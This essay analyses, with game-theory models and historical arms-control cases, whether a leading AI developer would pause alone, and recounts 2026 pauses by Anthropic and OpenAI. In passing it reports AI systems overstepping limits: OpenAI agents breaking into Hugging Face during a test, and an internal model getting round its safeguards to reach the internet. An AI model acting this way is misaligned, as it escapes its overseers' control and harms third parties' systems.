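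Redrawing the roles every round made a strong player much more likely to act alone. Each player is then the strong one about a third of the time, so if the strong player always volunteers, everybody averages 70 cents a round. That is the most a fair arrangement can give each of them, and more than the 63 cents that equal players with costs of 50 get by taking turns. With fixed roles, the same player pays every time. Healy and Pate also redrew roles or costs every round, as did Przepiorka and Diekmann in Zurich, so their strong players may have been more willing to act than permanently strong players would be.

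Fixed roles accounted for 30 per cent of the rounds. Adding those in which two or three players took turns brings the total to about 43 per cent, so these groups followed no steady pattern in more than half of the rounds. According to Przepiorka and colleagues, the strong player in *Take one for the team!* was more likely to do all the volunteering when the advantage was large, and some groups took turns when it was small.

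Before the Utrecht games, subjects divided money between themselves and a stranger, and in the first study the researchers grouped people who had made similar choices. Generous groups with equal costs took turns less than selfish ones, although the researchers had expected them to share the burden more. Apparently, several members of the generous groups often volunteered at once, while selfish players seem to have noticed sooner that one volunteer was enough. Generosity had no clear effect on whether a strong player acted alone, and its effect on turn-taking did not reappear in the second study.

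### From students to firms and states

Przepiorka and Diekmann describe a field experiment by Cramer and colleagues (1988) in which people heard somebody fall from a ladder. Trained nurses with another person present helped as often as people who were alone, but students with another person present helped less. This fits the idea that the best-placed bystander feels responsible whoever else is there, although nurses may also have a professional habit of helping.

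Przepiorka and Diekmann also cite *How chimpanzees solve collective action problems* (2012), by Schneider, Melis and Tomasello, who found that the highest-ranking chimpanzee in a group acts alone in a volunteer's dilemma. Because acting costs a high-ranking animal less, Przepiorka and Diekmann count this as support for their own results. But other chimpanzees can see an animal's rank, and rank brings other advantages, so a low cost may not be the reason the highest-ranking one acts.

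One of the best-supported findings about volunteering is that people are less likely to volunteer in larger groups. However, *Willingness to Volunteer Among Remote Workers Is Insensitive to the Team Size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2022) found no such effect among more than 2,000 workers in an online labour market. We should therefore be cautious about applying laboratory results on unequal costs to companies and governments.

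None of the players in these experiments represented a firm or a state. The students knew exactly what volunteering would cost and that one volunteer was enough, and they could lose only a few dollars by guessing wrong. An AI company would have to estimate its own cost of holding back and guess its rivals' costs. Healy and Pate's hidden-cost pairs are closer to that situation, and both kinds of failure were more common among them.

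Organisations may make fewer careless errors than students, because more people check each decision and more money depends on it. Fewer errors should make the strong player more likely to act alone in a pair, but not necessarily in a larger group. Firms also have reasons to bluff or commit themselves in advance, and most of these experiments didn't let students do either.

Two details of the experiments matter more for firms and states than the exact percentages. Strong players in Zurich's larger groups reached a rate of 84 per cent only after ten rounds of practice, which developers facing a possible disaster may not get. A company or country may also keep a low cost ratio for years, which makes it more like the Utrecht players with fixed roles, who acted alone in 30 per cent of rounds, than those whose roles changed, who acted alone in 54 per cent.

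## When one player's restraint protects everyone

Restraint fits the volunteer's dilemma only if one player's restraint is enough to prevent the danger, and many dangers don't meet that condition. The swimmer at the lake saves the victim whether or not anyone else jumps in. A company that pauses its AI development may achieve much less, because a rival can build the dangerous system anyway. In that case, the pause sets the company back without protecting anyone.

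### Three kinds of public good

Public goods differ in how individual contributions combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) corrects and extends Hirshleifer's 1983 classification of these goods. The level of a best-shot good depends only on the largest contribution, that of a summation good on the total, and that of a weakest-link good on the smallest contribution.

Three farms in a flood valley can illustrate each case. If any farm can mend the dam, the best repair determines whether it holds. If the valley has flooded and each farm is pumping out water, every litre helps. If each farm looks after its own stretch of the river bank, the water comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the neighbours build theirs.

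| Kind of good | What counts | Amount provided if the farms contribute 2, 5 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-shot | Largest contribution | 9 |
| Summation | Total | 16 |
| Weakest-link | Smallest contribution | 2 |

The volunteer's dilemma is a best-shot good in which each contribution is all or nothing.

Some goods lie between summation and weakest-link, and Hirshleifer describes them with the formula

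X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_I x_I.

X is the amount of the good, the x's are the contributions ranked from smallest to largest, and the w's are their weights. If every weight is 1, the good is a summation good. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the others have weights of 0, it is a weakest-link good. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the three farms would get 5.4, and the larger contributions would help, but less per unit than the smallest.

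In a weakest-link game, the smallest contribution determines everyone's protection, so no player gains by contributing more than the least active one. Suppose the danger depends on whichever of two developers moves faster, and one would delay by up to twelve months while the other would delay by at most four. The more willing developer gains nothing from delaying a fifth month, so both delay by at most four. They could also get stuck at any shorter delay, since neither gains by delaying longer than the other. The strong player can't provide the restraint alone, even if it wants to.

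People therefore have the least incentive to leave the work to others with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer found this pattern in experiments where people contributed in turn (*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, 1989).

AI restraint could be any of the three. Suppose two companies each skip safety tests only because the other is close behind. If either drops out, the other has time to test, so one withdrawal protects both. This is a volunteer's dilemma only because there are two companies; if there were three, the remaining two would still be racing. If instead any developer that builds a certain system can cause a worldwide disaster, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer.

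I would expect most cases to fall between summation and weakest-link.

 One careless developer can cause a disaster, but having fewer of them leaves fewer chances for it to happen.

### Alliances and their largest member

Military alliances are the best-studied case in which states' contributions are added together. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, treat deterrence as a public good because an army that deters an attack on one ally can protect another at little extra cost. Each member buys forces only while the next unit is worth more to it than the price, and ignores the benefit to its allies.

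In their example, two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, pay the same price for defence. To use invented numbers, each unit costs 8, and Big Atlantis, which is twice the size, values every unit twice as much.

| Unit of defence | Worth to Little Atlantis | Worth to Big Atlantis | Worth to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| 2nd | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| 3rd | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| 4th | 5 | 10 | 15 |
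| 5th | 3 | 6 | 9 |

On its own, Little Atlantis would buy two units and Big Atlantis would buy four. As allies, they buy only four in total. Once Big Atlantis has bought four, a fifth would be worth only 3 to Little Atlantis, so it buys nothing. Big Atlantis pays the full cost and gets two thirds of the benefit. The alliance also buys too little, since a fifth unit would be worth 9 to both countries combined.

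Big Atlantis is the strong player here because it faces the same cost as Little Atlantis and has more to gain. This game has no equilibrium in which the weak player does the work. If Little Atlantis bought its two units, Big Atlantis would add two more, and Little Atlantis would then save money by cutting its own. The volunteer's dilemma can have such an equilibrium because the weak player's single act provides everything the strong player wants.

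Olson and Zeckhauser expect a less extreme split in practice. The more a country spends on defence, the less it has left for other things and the less it will pay for another unit of defence. Small allies therefore contribute something, but less than their share. In an all-out war even this imbalance may disappear. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American mobilisation gave it more and more help.

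They tested the theory on 14 NATO members in 1964. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the share it spent was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Portugal was a clear exception. It had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 per cent. Some of its forces were fighting an independence movement in Angola, which had nothing to do with NATO.

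For shared facilities such as pipelines and supply depots, each member paid an agreed percentage of any new spending. The correlation was −0.54, so smaller economies tended to pay a larger share of their income. A general willingness among large countries to pay more can't explain both results. But the agreed percentages may not be the only reason for the reversal, because many smaller members also had these facilities on their own soil and eventually owned them.

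A large ally also finds it hard to bargain for a smaller share of the burden. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that it loses more than a small ally does by withholding its contribution, and gains less from any extra help it extracts. An American threat to stop spending on defence would have had little credibility, because the United States might have lost its independence before it could resume spending.

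Later studies give the theory mixed support. Large countries may spend more because they have interests worldwide, which would produce the 1964 pattern even if no country relied on another. Neumayer and Plumper (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, therefore looked at how the smaller allies' spending responded to growth in American and Soviet spending from 1956 to 1988. They found that most of the smaller allies free-rode, but that the smallest did so no more than the mid-sized ones.

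Other researchers found an even weaker link with size. Joshua Alley examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that members with small economies free-ride, according to PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances?*. A 2021 note from the Statecraft Lab, where Alley was a researcher, suggests that allied security may be only partly a public good, or that allies bargain over who pays. Pedersen, Ohrt and Svendsen (2023) found that the size of a NATO member's economy does not determine the share it spends, and that private rewards for contributing reduce free-riding by small allies.

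Some of NATO's smaller members now spend the largest shares of their GDP on defence. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, gives 2026 estimates of 5.33 per cent for Lithuania, 5.11 for Estonia and 4.92 for Latvia, against just over 3 per cent for the United States. The United States still spends more than all the other members combined, at about 850 billion dollars against 634 billion.

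The obvious explanation for the Baltic states' high spending is that they are next to Russia. Krüger and Neugart (2026), in *Contributing to the global public good*, compared NATO members with artificial counterparts built from other countries' data. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, members bordering Russia or Ukraine raised their spending more than their counterparts did, and the remaining members did not cut theirs. Olson and Zeckhauser's model allows for this, since a country may value defence more because of its location. But a small country that could rely fully on American forces would still have little reason to spend 5 per cent. The Baltic states seem to be buying something their allies' spending doesn't provide, such as troops already in place or insurance against allies who fail to come. E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* also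 mentions that states often distrust their allies and fear depending on them too much.

The player with most at stake may well contribute most, but its size alone is a poor guide to what it has at stake. Defence and restraint also differ in how much they depend on what others do. An extra division strengthens an alliance even if the other members add nothing, but a pause in AI development may achieve very little if other developers carry on, because they can build what the pausing company did not.

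### When acting alone is worthwhile

Let e be the share of the danger that a player's restraint removes when nobody else holds back. In the volunteer's dilemma e is 1. If removing the whole danger is worth U, and removing part of it is worth a proportional amount, a player will hold back alone only if

e × U > K.

Dividing by U gives e > K/U, so a player gains from lone restraint only if it removes a share of the danger greater than its cost ratio. A player with a ratio of 0.4 has to remove more than 40 per cent of the danger.

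Here is an invented example with a leader and one follower, each of which values complete safety at 100.

| Player | Cost (K) | Share removed (e) | Gain (e × U) | Holds back alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, effective pause | 40 | 0.6 | 60 | Yes |
| Leader, less effective pause | 40 | 0.3 | 30 | No |
| Follower | 10 | 0.05 | 5 | No |

The follower, with a cost ratio of 0.1, is the strong player, and risk dominance would select it to volunteer in an ordinary volunteer's dilemma. Here it never pauses alone, even though its cost is only a quarter of the leader's, because its pause hardly reduces the danger. The leader can be the only player with a reason to hold back, though it is the weak player.

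When e is 0.3, the leader's refusal to pause lowers the pair's combined payoff. A pause would bring each player 30, or 60 in total, but the leader would lose 40 by pausing. If the players can trade money or concessions, the follower could give the leader 15 in return for a pause. The leader would then be 5 better off than if neither paused, and the follower 15 better off.

We also need to know what happens if both players hold back. The next table keeps the same costs and benefits and changes only how much danger each combination of choices removes.

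| Leader alone | Follower alone | Both | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | Either one holds back (volunteer's dilemma) |
| 60% | 5% | 65% | Only the leader holds back |
| 30% | 5% | 35% | Nobody holds back |
| 30% | 5% | 100% | Both hold back or neither does (stag hunt) |
| 60% | 5% | 100% | Both hold back |

Only the top row has the mixed equilibrium in which the strong player is least likely to act. In the second row, the leader does better by pausing whatever the follower does, so it has no reason to wait for the follower.

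In the bottom row, the leader's pause gives the follower a reason to join. Once the leader has removed 60 per cent of the danger, the follower can remove the other 40 per cent by giving up 10. The leader can therefore pause first without a promise from the follower. In the row above, the follower would be just as willing to join, but a leader that isn't sure of this may never pause.

### What determines the effect of a pause

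The more developers there are, the less one developer's restraint reduces the danger. Suppose three developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is about 27 per cent. If one stops and nobody takes its place, the risk falls to 19 per cent, which removes about 30 per cent of the danger. With ten such developers, one stopping removes only about 6 per cent of the danger. This differs from the diffusion of responsibility because a bystander in a crowd can still save the victim, whereas one developer among ten can do little even if it is willing.

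If the danger comes from whoever builds a certain system first, e depends mainly on how quickly rivals catch up. Suppose the leader stops just before building it and everyone uses the delay for safety work that removes a tenth of the original danger each month. If the nearest rival is six months behind and works independently, the pause gains six months, and e is 0.6. If the rival is three months behind, e is 0.3. Pausing for longer than the rival's lag would not help, because the rival would build the system anyway.

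Rivals may also depend on the leader's advances, by copying its published methods, training on its models' answers or learning from its products which ideas work. If a rival gets a share s of its progress this way, the leader's pause slows the rival down, and a gap of L months takes L/(1 − s) months to close.

| Rival's distance behind | Share of its progress that comes from the leader | Delay gained | e |
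|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 6 months | 0.6 |
| 3 months | None | 3 months | 0.3 |
| 3 months | Half | 6 months | 0.6 |

A short lead over an imitator can therefore be as useful as a long lead over an independent rival. The leader also gives up less by pausing when its rivals depend on it, because it keeps its position for longer. But it has to hold back what its rivals learn from. If it stops training new models but keeps publishing its methods and selling access to existing models, the rivals may lose very little.

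A pause can also speed up rivals. If the leader's customers, investors and staff move to a rival and the rival's speed doubles as a result, a six-month gap closes in three months and e falls from 0.6 to 0.3, which is enough to change the leader's decision in the example above.

### Costs that fall when others join

So far each player's cost has been fixed. But much of the cost of a pause is falling behind rivals, and a company falls less far behind if its rivals pause too. Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, study a game with identical players in which each volunteer's cost falls as more players volunteer. The good is worth 1 to each player, a lone volunteer bears a cost of c, and each of k volunteers bears c^k. If c is 0.5, two volunteers bear 0.25 each and five bear about 0.03 each.

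One volunteer is still enough in this game, so the equilibria without randomising have exactly one volunteer. When everybody randomises, the falling cost makes people more willing to volunteer. When c is 0.5, the chance that nobody acts falls from 25 to 11 per cent in a pair and from 42 to 20 per cent in a group of five.

Amir and colleagues emphasise that a larger group can be more likely to provide the good, which reverses the usual result. This effect is less important than it sounds, because by their formula a larger group always does better only if the cost c is below about 0.15, and at that cost even a pair fails less than once in a thousand times.

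Their result on efficiency matters more for restraint. The group's total cost is k × c^k, which is always lowest when either one player or everyone volunteers. With five players and c at 0.5, the total is 0.5 with one volunteer and only 0.16 with five. Full participation is not an equilibrium, because any player could stop and still enjoy the good. But stopping would save that player only 0.03, so a small penalty or some concern for reputation could be enough to keep everyone volunteering.

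Players who meet repeatedly may not need a penalty. In *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing*, Amir, Liu and colleagues study volunteers who split a fixed cost equally. They find that tacit cooperation is hardest to sustain with two volunteers and becomes easier as more join. Considering efficiency and fairness as well, they favour having everyone volunteer.

Reducing what players lose by pausing can also help when one player's restraint is not enough. In the example where the leader's pause removes 30 per cent of the danger but loses it 40, and the follower's removes 5 per cent but loses it 10, neither pauses alone. If they paused together, the leader might lose only 10 and the follower only 2. Each would then benefit from pausing if it expected the other to pause, since the leader would gain 30 and lose 10, and the follower would gain 5 and lose 2. Neither would have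 to volunteer alone, but each would need some assurance that the other would pause.

### Three cases of states holding back alone

States have sometimes given up a weapon or a kind of test without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Three cases show how differently rivals can respond.

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. The United States gave up little, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and its military doubted how useful germs would be in war. The biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued to the administration that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. If he was right, ending the research would also slow other countries, just as a leading AI developer that stopped would slow rivals that depend on its advances.

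Britain had already proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. In 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand that any treaty also cover chemical weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former senior manager of the programme, recalled that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had stopped. More than 180 states have now joined the convention, though most might never have built such weapons anyway.

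In August 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the moratorium several times and let American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The Reagan administration replied that it needed tests to develop new weapons and keep existing ones reliable, and it carried out more than 20 during the moratorium. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

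Gorbachev announced another moratorium in October 1991, and this time the United States followed within a year. It has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since September 1992. The offer was much the same as in 1985. The main difference was that the United States had less to lose by joining, because the Cold War had ended and new warheads mattered less to it.

In April 2022 the United States pledged not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from the ground, air or sea. Five months earlier, a Russian test had left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris in orbit. The United States gave up little, since it could still develop such missiles and test them without hitting a satellite. It also had more satellites to protect than any other country. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the same commitment, and more than 30 other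 countries had done so by the end of 2023. Russia, China and India, the only other countries that have destroyed satellites in tests, were not among them.

| Restraint | Cost to the state | Main rivals' response | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons, 1969 | Low | Soviet Union signed a treaty and secretly broke it | Still in force |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985 | Higher, and rising while the US tested | US continued testing | Ended after 18 months |
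| US anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Low | Russia and China voted against the UN resolution | Rivals had not joined by the end of 2023 |

In 1969 and 2022, the United States could hold back without serious loss, whatever its main rivals did. The Soviet moratorium would have been worth much more if the United States had joined, and it ended when the United States didn't. These three cases fit the condition that e × U must exceed K, but they are too few to establish a general rule. The countries that followed most readily had little to give up, so the number of followers exaggerates how much danger the restraint removed.

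The cases also differ in what rivals could see. Seismometers can detect all but the smallest underground nuclear explosions, and a destroyed satellite leaves debris that other countries can track. A biological laboratory that has shut down looks much like one working in secret, which made it easier for the Soviet Union both to doubt the Americans and to cheat. A pause in AI development is closer to the biological case, because rivals can see that a company has stopped releasing models but not whether it has stopped training them.

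## Whether AI leaders would hold back, and what they have done

The company leading in AI has the most time to spare, but it may also have the most to lose by slowing down. Whether it is the strong player therefore depends on how long its lead is and how fast its losses grow once the lead is gone. There is some evidence from 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading companies, each slowed part of their work while their rivals carried on.

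### Spending a lead

A company with a lead can spend some of it on safety and still finish first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, turn this idea into a model. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

c − s.

The team with the highest score builds a powerful AI first, and that AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

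Suppose everyone knows everyone else's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least e. The next table gives the remaining chance of disaster.

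| Lead (Δ) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Up to this level, the leader gives up nothing by adding safety, because it still wins. Above it, the leader's expected payoff drops sharply. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 and expect a payoff of 0.6. If it goes slightly higher, the second team cuts its own safety to just under 0.3 and wins. The leader's expected payoff then falls to about 0.15, and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 70 per cent. In this model, then, a leader's cost ratio is near zero for a pause shorter than its lead and high for a longer one.

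As the number of competitors grows, the leader's average lead shrinks and disaster becomes more likely. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five cuts the average gap between the top two from a third to a sixth and raises the average chance of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues also find that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

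The model's weakest assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported security breaches by their own AI systems (The Straits Times, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*, 2026). A company in second or third place can evidently do harm too, even if the leader is cautious.

### How long the leads are

The main argument against treating the leader as the strong player is the revenue it would lose by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each month of standing still costs the leading firm more than the firm behind it. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, according to *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* by Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. Martin thinks investors' likely reaction gives either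 company a strong reason not to slow down, even if it sincerely wants to.

The leads are also short. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on its index on 28 October, when only selected users had access. Three weeks later, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's newest model third. As a coding agent, the newest Google model matched Fable 5.2 at about half the cost per task.

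Such rankings measure a lead only roughly. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have almost the same score on the research group Epoch AI's benchmark index. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Fable scored 17 points higher when Epoch gave both models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Rankings also leave out models that companies have trained but not released, so a company can't be sure how far ahead it is.

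Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

The gap in computing power looks much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares two sites, not two countries, and Chinese companies have also used American chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November the United States has required licences for chips used in this way. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI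 model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access completely. An American pause could then last longer before a Chinese company caught up.

On these figures, a leading company could pause for weeks, perhaps a few months, without losing its place. If all the American companies paused together, they might have between six months and a year. Amodei made the same calculation in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes him as saying that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. In the race model's terms, he puts the enmity between the two countries close to 1, so a given lead allows little safety.

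### The first pauses

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave it to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with some requests passed to a weaker model. Amodei later cited the episode as a sacrifice made for safety. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he said that Anthropic had turned away firms under Chinese control and had held Mythos back for four months, which presumably includes time before the April announcement.

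Holding back a release is different from holding back development. Anthropic gave up some sales in those months, but it could keep using the model itself and training its successors, so its position in the race may hardly have suffered. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic had a lead it could give up, at least in that skill.

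In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. It says companies had not already slowed down because each company and each country is under intense pressure not to do so alone. The signatories include Amodei, two of OpenAI's most senior researchers and the chief scientist of Meta AI. Few of them seem to have regarded restraint as something one company could provide for everyone. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

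OpenAI did slow down the next month, although largely because of its own problems. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. The company also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company put later training plans on hold and, for two weeks, stopped Astra's reinforcement training, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

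OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, less than four weeks after that post. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand was so heavy that the company temporarily stopped selling its most expensive subscription to new customers. OpenAI evidently hadn't lost its market because of the pause. Siddiqui also reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. Two days earlier, the title of Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, had described the company's position, which was much like that of the flatmates with the filthy kitchen.

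### What the chief executives agreed to

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps.

| Step | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees | Each company, starting with Anthropic |
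| Agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government support |
| Coordinate with authoritarian governments | The United States and other democracies |

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which lets outsiders check whether a company keeps its promises but doesn't by itself slow anything down. Amodei also said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

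Berkowitz reports that the heads of three rival companies endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, wrote that Amodei was right. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but thought the details needed work. None of the three statements committed a company to slowing down by a specific amount.

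In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), and kept the right to redact confidential information and to request publication delays. This is the clearest case in 2026 of one company taking a first step and a rival following. Neither company had to give up any progress, so it is weak evidence that rivals would follow a pause that slowed their own work.

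### A delay of six weeks

Amodei announced a greater sacrifice on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from very large amounts of data. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He called six weeks very substantial in a race this close. If a lead of a few months means three, Anthropic had given up about half of it.

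The company took several other steps at the same time:

- More than 100 employees moved to safety work, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports.
- For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.
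- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland adds that this estimate is probably slightly too low. The gain is small because Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay.

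The waiting period would have more effect if Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how long such rules would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability.

| Measure | Estimate by | What it postpones | Median or modelled delay |
|---|---|---|---|
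| Pretraining six weeks late | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The waiting period delays each stage by little more than its own length, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and even the 60-day rule provides much less time than that.

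These estimates count only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal and its next model better aligned, the benefit could be worth more than two or three days. But most of that benefit would come from Anthropic's own model being safer, and rivals' models would be just as dangerous as before.

Critics focused on the size of the offer. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After the second, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the 50 to 85 and repeated that the driver should stop. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since a company that had just finished pretraining might spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders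 cannot rule this out from the announcement, but METR's staff inside the company are better placed to do so if their access covers training plans.

### What rivals did meanwhile

OpenAI had slowed down again in September, delaying the training of its most powerful models after an internal model got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. They also argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

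OpenAI also decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. It hopes companies will use this to judge when a model has reached an agreed limit. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more knowledge of each other's capabilities raises the risk. But that model doesn't include agreements for companies to check, and OpenAI is trying to make such an agreement workable.

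Companies did not noticeably slow their releases. Between the September endorsements and the end of November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks. OpenAI's pauses did not visibly lead Google to hold back, and Anthropic announced its delay only on 30 November, too late to have influenced any of these releases. The releases did not necessarily break any promise, because companies may have trained the models before September and nobody had promised to release fewer.

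Chinese developers did not join either. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. The two governments have taken a smaller step together toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed the White House's work on it in a note to his second essay.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to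 stay ahead. Lifland would thus use the whole lead to try to get China to join, whereas Amodei would use part of it for safety work.

### Who gains from restraint

Berkowitz reports that on the day of the September endorsements, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, Sacks wrote, their appeals were an election ploy or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established firms from competition. Berkowitz thought supporting a slowdown might be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown.

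Anthropic's delay counts in its favour by Sacks's test, because the company acted before any law required it to. But the delay may have cost it little. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. In September, by contrast, AI shares had fallen after all the companies called for a slowdown. Investors may have thought that a six-week delay would do Anthropic little financial harm, or that the laws Amodei proposed would suit it. We can't tell which from one morning's price, and the shares had already been recovering from a fall below their original offer price.

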